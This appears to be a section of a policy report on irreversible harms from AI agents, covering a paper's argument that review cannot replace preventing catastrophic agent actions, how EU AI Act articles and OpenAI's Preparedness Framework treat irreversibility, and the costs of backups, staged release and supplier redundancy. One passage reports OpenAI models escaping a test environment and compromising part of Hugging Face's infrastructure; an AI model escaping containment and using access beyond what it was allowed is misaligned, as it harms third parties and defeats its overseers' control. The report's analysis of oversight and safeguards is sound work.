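Some actions by AI agents can't be reversed. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), who work at the US Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity, show when a company can't compensate for this by checking the agent's actions more. They consider an agent that can cause both recoverable losses and catastrophic ones, such as those from an irrevocable transfer of money. The company can review the agent's actions, make them easier to reverse, or make catastrophic actions impossible, for example by withholding permission for such transfers.

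The company sets a limit on its expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst cases, here the worst 1 per cent. Without prevention, this average is at least

θ × min{1, p/(1 − τ)}

where θ is the smallest loss from a catastrophic action, p is the probability of such an action in a session, and τ is 0.99. In their illustration, θ is $50,000 and p is about 0.0059. Catastrophes therefore make up about 59 per cent of the worst 1 per cent of sessions, and the average loss in those sessions is at least $29,000. The company's limit is $2,500, so no amount of review or reversal can meet it. The cheapest acceptable design makes about 99 per cent of the catastrophic actions impossible.

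The conclusion follows mainly from the assumption that review can't stop catastrophic actions. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that if review stops some of them, it can partly replace prevention. But in their simulation, the average loss in the worst 1 per cent of sessions was about $148,000 even with unlimited review and reversal of everything else. Review would have to catch about 98 per cent of the catastrophic actions to bring that below $2,500. In a separate simulation where reviewers could block such actions but had limited capacity, about 660 irreversible events per million sessions still got through.

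These figures are illustrative and don't come from a real company. The result is most useful as a design test, in which a company asks whether anyone can stop each action before it takes effect. The answer can change, as it did when Railway began to delay deletions.

### What rules count as irreversible

The European Union's AI Act sets stricter requirements for high-risk uses of AI. Before the European Commission adds a use to the high-risk list, Article 7(2) requires it to consider several factors, including how easily people can correct or reverse the outcome. Outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights don't count as easily reversible, so a company can't argue that a wrongful decision hardly matters because someone could overturn it on appeal. But the rule also puts a week without benefits in the same category as a permanent injury.

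Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act counts death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of fundamental-rights obligations as serious incidents, whether or not they can be reversed. Disruption of critical infrastructure counts only if it is "serious and irreversible". A power cut that engineers repair after a week may therefore not qualify on that ground, although it would qualify on another if a patient died. The condition can also make prompt reporting difficult, because nobody may know in the first hours of a failure whether it is permanent.

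Companies may disclose events that fit the definition poorly. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* notes that OpenAI informed the EU's AI Office after its models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. Engineers can rebuild machines after such a break-in, so the disruption may be reversible.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies its "instantaneous or irremediable" test to capabilities rather than incidents. A slow harm can meet that test if nobody could remedy it, but the other criteria are more likely to exclude it because the risk must also be plausible, severe, measurable, and new compared with what was possible in 2021. OpenAI tracked persuasion as a separate category in the 2023 version but left it to other company policies in the 2025 version.

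| Rule | What it decides | Slow harms it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 7(2) | Which uses join the high-risk list | Effects that build up across many systems, such as a shortage of trained people |
| AI Act, Article 3(49) | What counts as a serious incident | Lost skills, dependence and polluted training data, unless they lead to a qualifying event |
| Preparedness Framework | Which capabilities OpenAI tracks most closely | Emotional dependence, lost skills and other harms that are spread thinly or hard to measure |

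Article 7(2) comes closest to covering dependence, because another of its factors is whether people can reasonably opt out of an AI system's outcome. This factor protects a job applicant who can't avoid automated screening, but it is less suited to a hospital that freely chose its system and can no longer manage without it.

Environmental law offers another model. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) finds an implicit understanding of option value in the US National Environmental Policy Act, which has long required federal agencies to describe the irreversible commitments of resources that a major project would involve. An organisation introducing AI could write a similar statement, listing the skills, records and alternative suppliers it expects to lose. The statement would make the organisation consider these losses while it could still change its plans, though it would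 not prevent them.

### What it costs to keep harm reversible

Organisations can also make harm easier to undo, and the two-period example roughly shows the value of doing so. Being able to stop the system is worth 6 to an operator who would otherwise deploy irreversibly, but only 2 to one who could wait for the answer, because waiting is already worth 8.

| Measure | What it helps to undo | Main costs |
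|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Faults and misuse that appear early | Benefits lost during the early stages, and monitoring |
| Tested backups | Deleted or altered files | Storage, recovery drills, and keeping unwanted data for longer |
| Records of training data | Poisoned or polluted data | Legal exposure, and retraining if the developer needs it |
| Practice without AI | Lost skills | Staff time, and poorer results while the AI is off |
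| Ability to change supplier | Dependence on one company | A second system to connect, test and maintain |

Staging a release isn't worthwhile if the operator can stop a full release and undo its effects. In the example, starting at one-tenth scale would lower the value from 10 to 8.2. If the operator can't stop the full release, the same trial raises the value from 4 to 7.6. Companies therefore have more reason to stage the release of model weights than a small change to a hosted chatbot. For weights, a useful first stage is to host the model before publishing the files.

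A company can rely on a backup only if someone has restored data from it and the agent that might delete the original can't also delete the copy. It can test the backup by rebuilding a working database from it every few months, which takes staff time but may reveal that the copy is three months old. As the recovery experiments with agents showed, a restore can overwrite newer work, so the company also needs a record of changes made since the backup. Holding deleted files for a few days can mean keeping personal data that someone has asked the company to erase.

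Storing training data is cheap compared with training a large model. A collection of 15 trillion tokens, at about four bytes each, takes up about 60 terabytes. At $25 per terabyte a month, one copy would cost about $1,500 a month. Legal risk probably deters developers from keeping the data more than cost does, because a full record could help copyright holders prove that a developer used their work.

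Practising without AI may harm patients. Suppose a hospital carries out 1,000 colonoscopies a year, and its doctors find growths in 32 per cent of patients when they use AI and 28 per cent when they don't. If the hospital switches the AI off for a tenth of the examinations, doctors will miss growths in about four more patients a year. Simulators avoid that harm but take doctors away from patients, and they may not exercise the same skills.

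The Cloudflare outage showed that a second supplier is useful only if it doesn't fail along with the first. Agents that share a model can also fail together. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's simulations, a group of 256 agents sharing one model needed about five times as much protection per agent as 256 agents that failed independently. An organisation also has to practise switching suppliers on real work from time to time. Otherwise it may discover during an outage that its instructions, staff training and other software all depend on the first supplier.

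The organisation bears most of these costs now, while many of the benefits go to other people later. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) models how this problem affects human abilities. Users in the model value their future ability to handle unfamiliar problems, but less than society does, so they rely on AI more than is best for everyone. If organisations behave in the same way, they will spend too little on practice and alternatives, even when they understand the risk.
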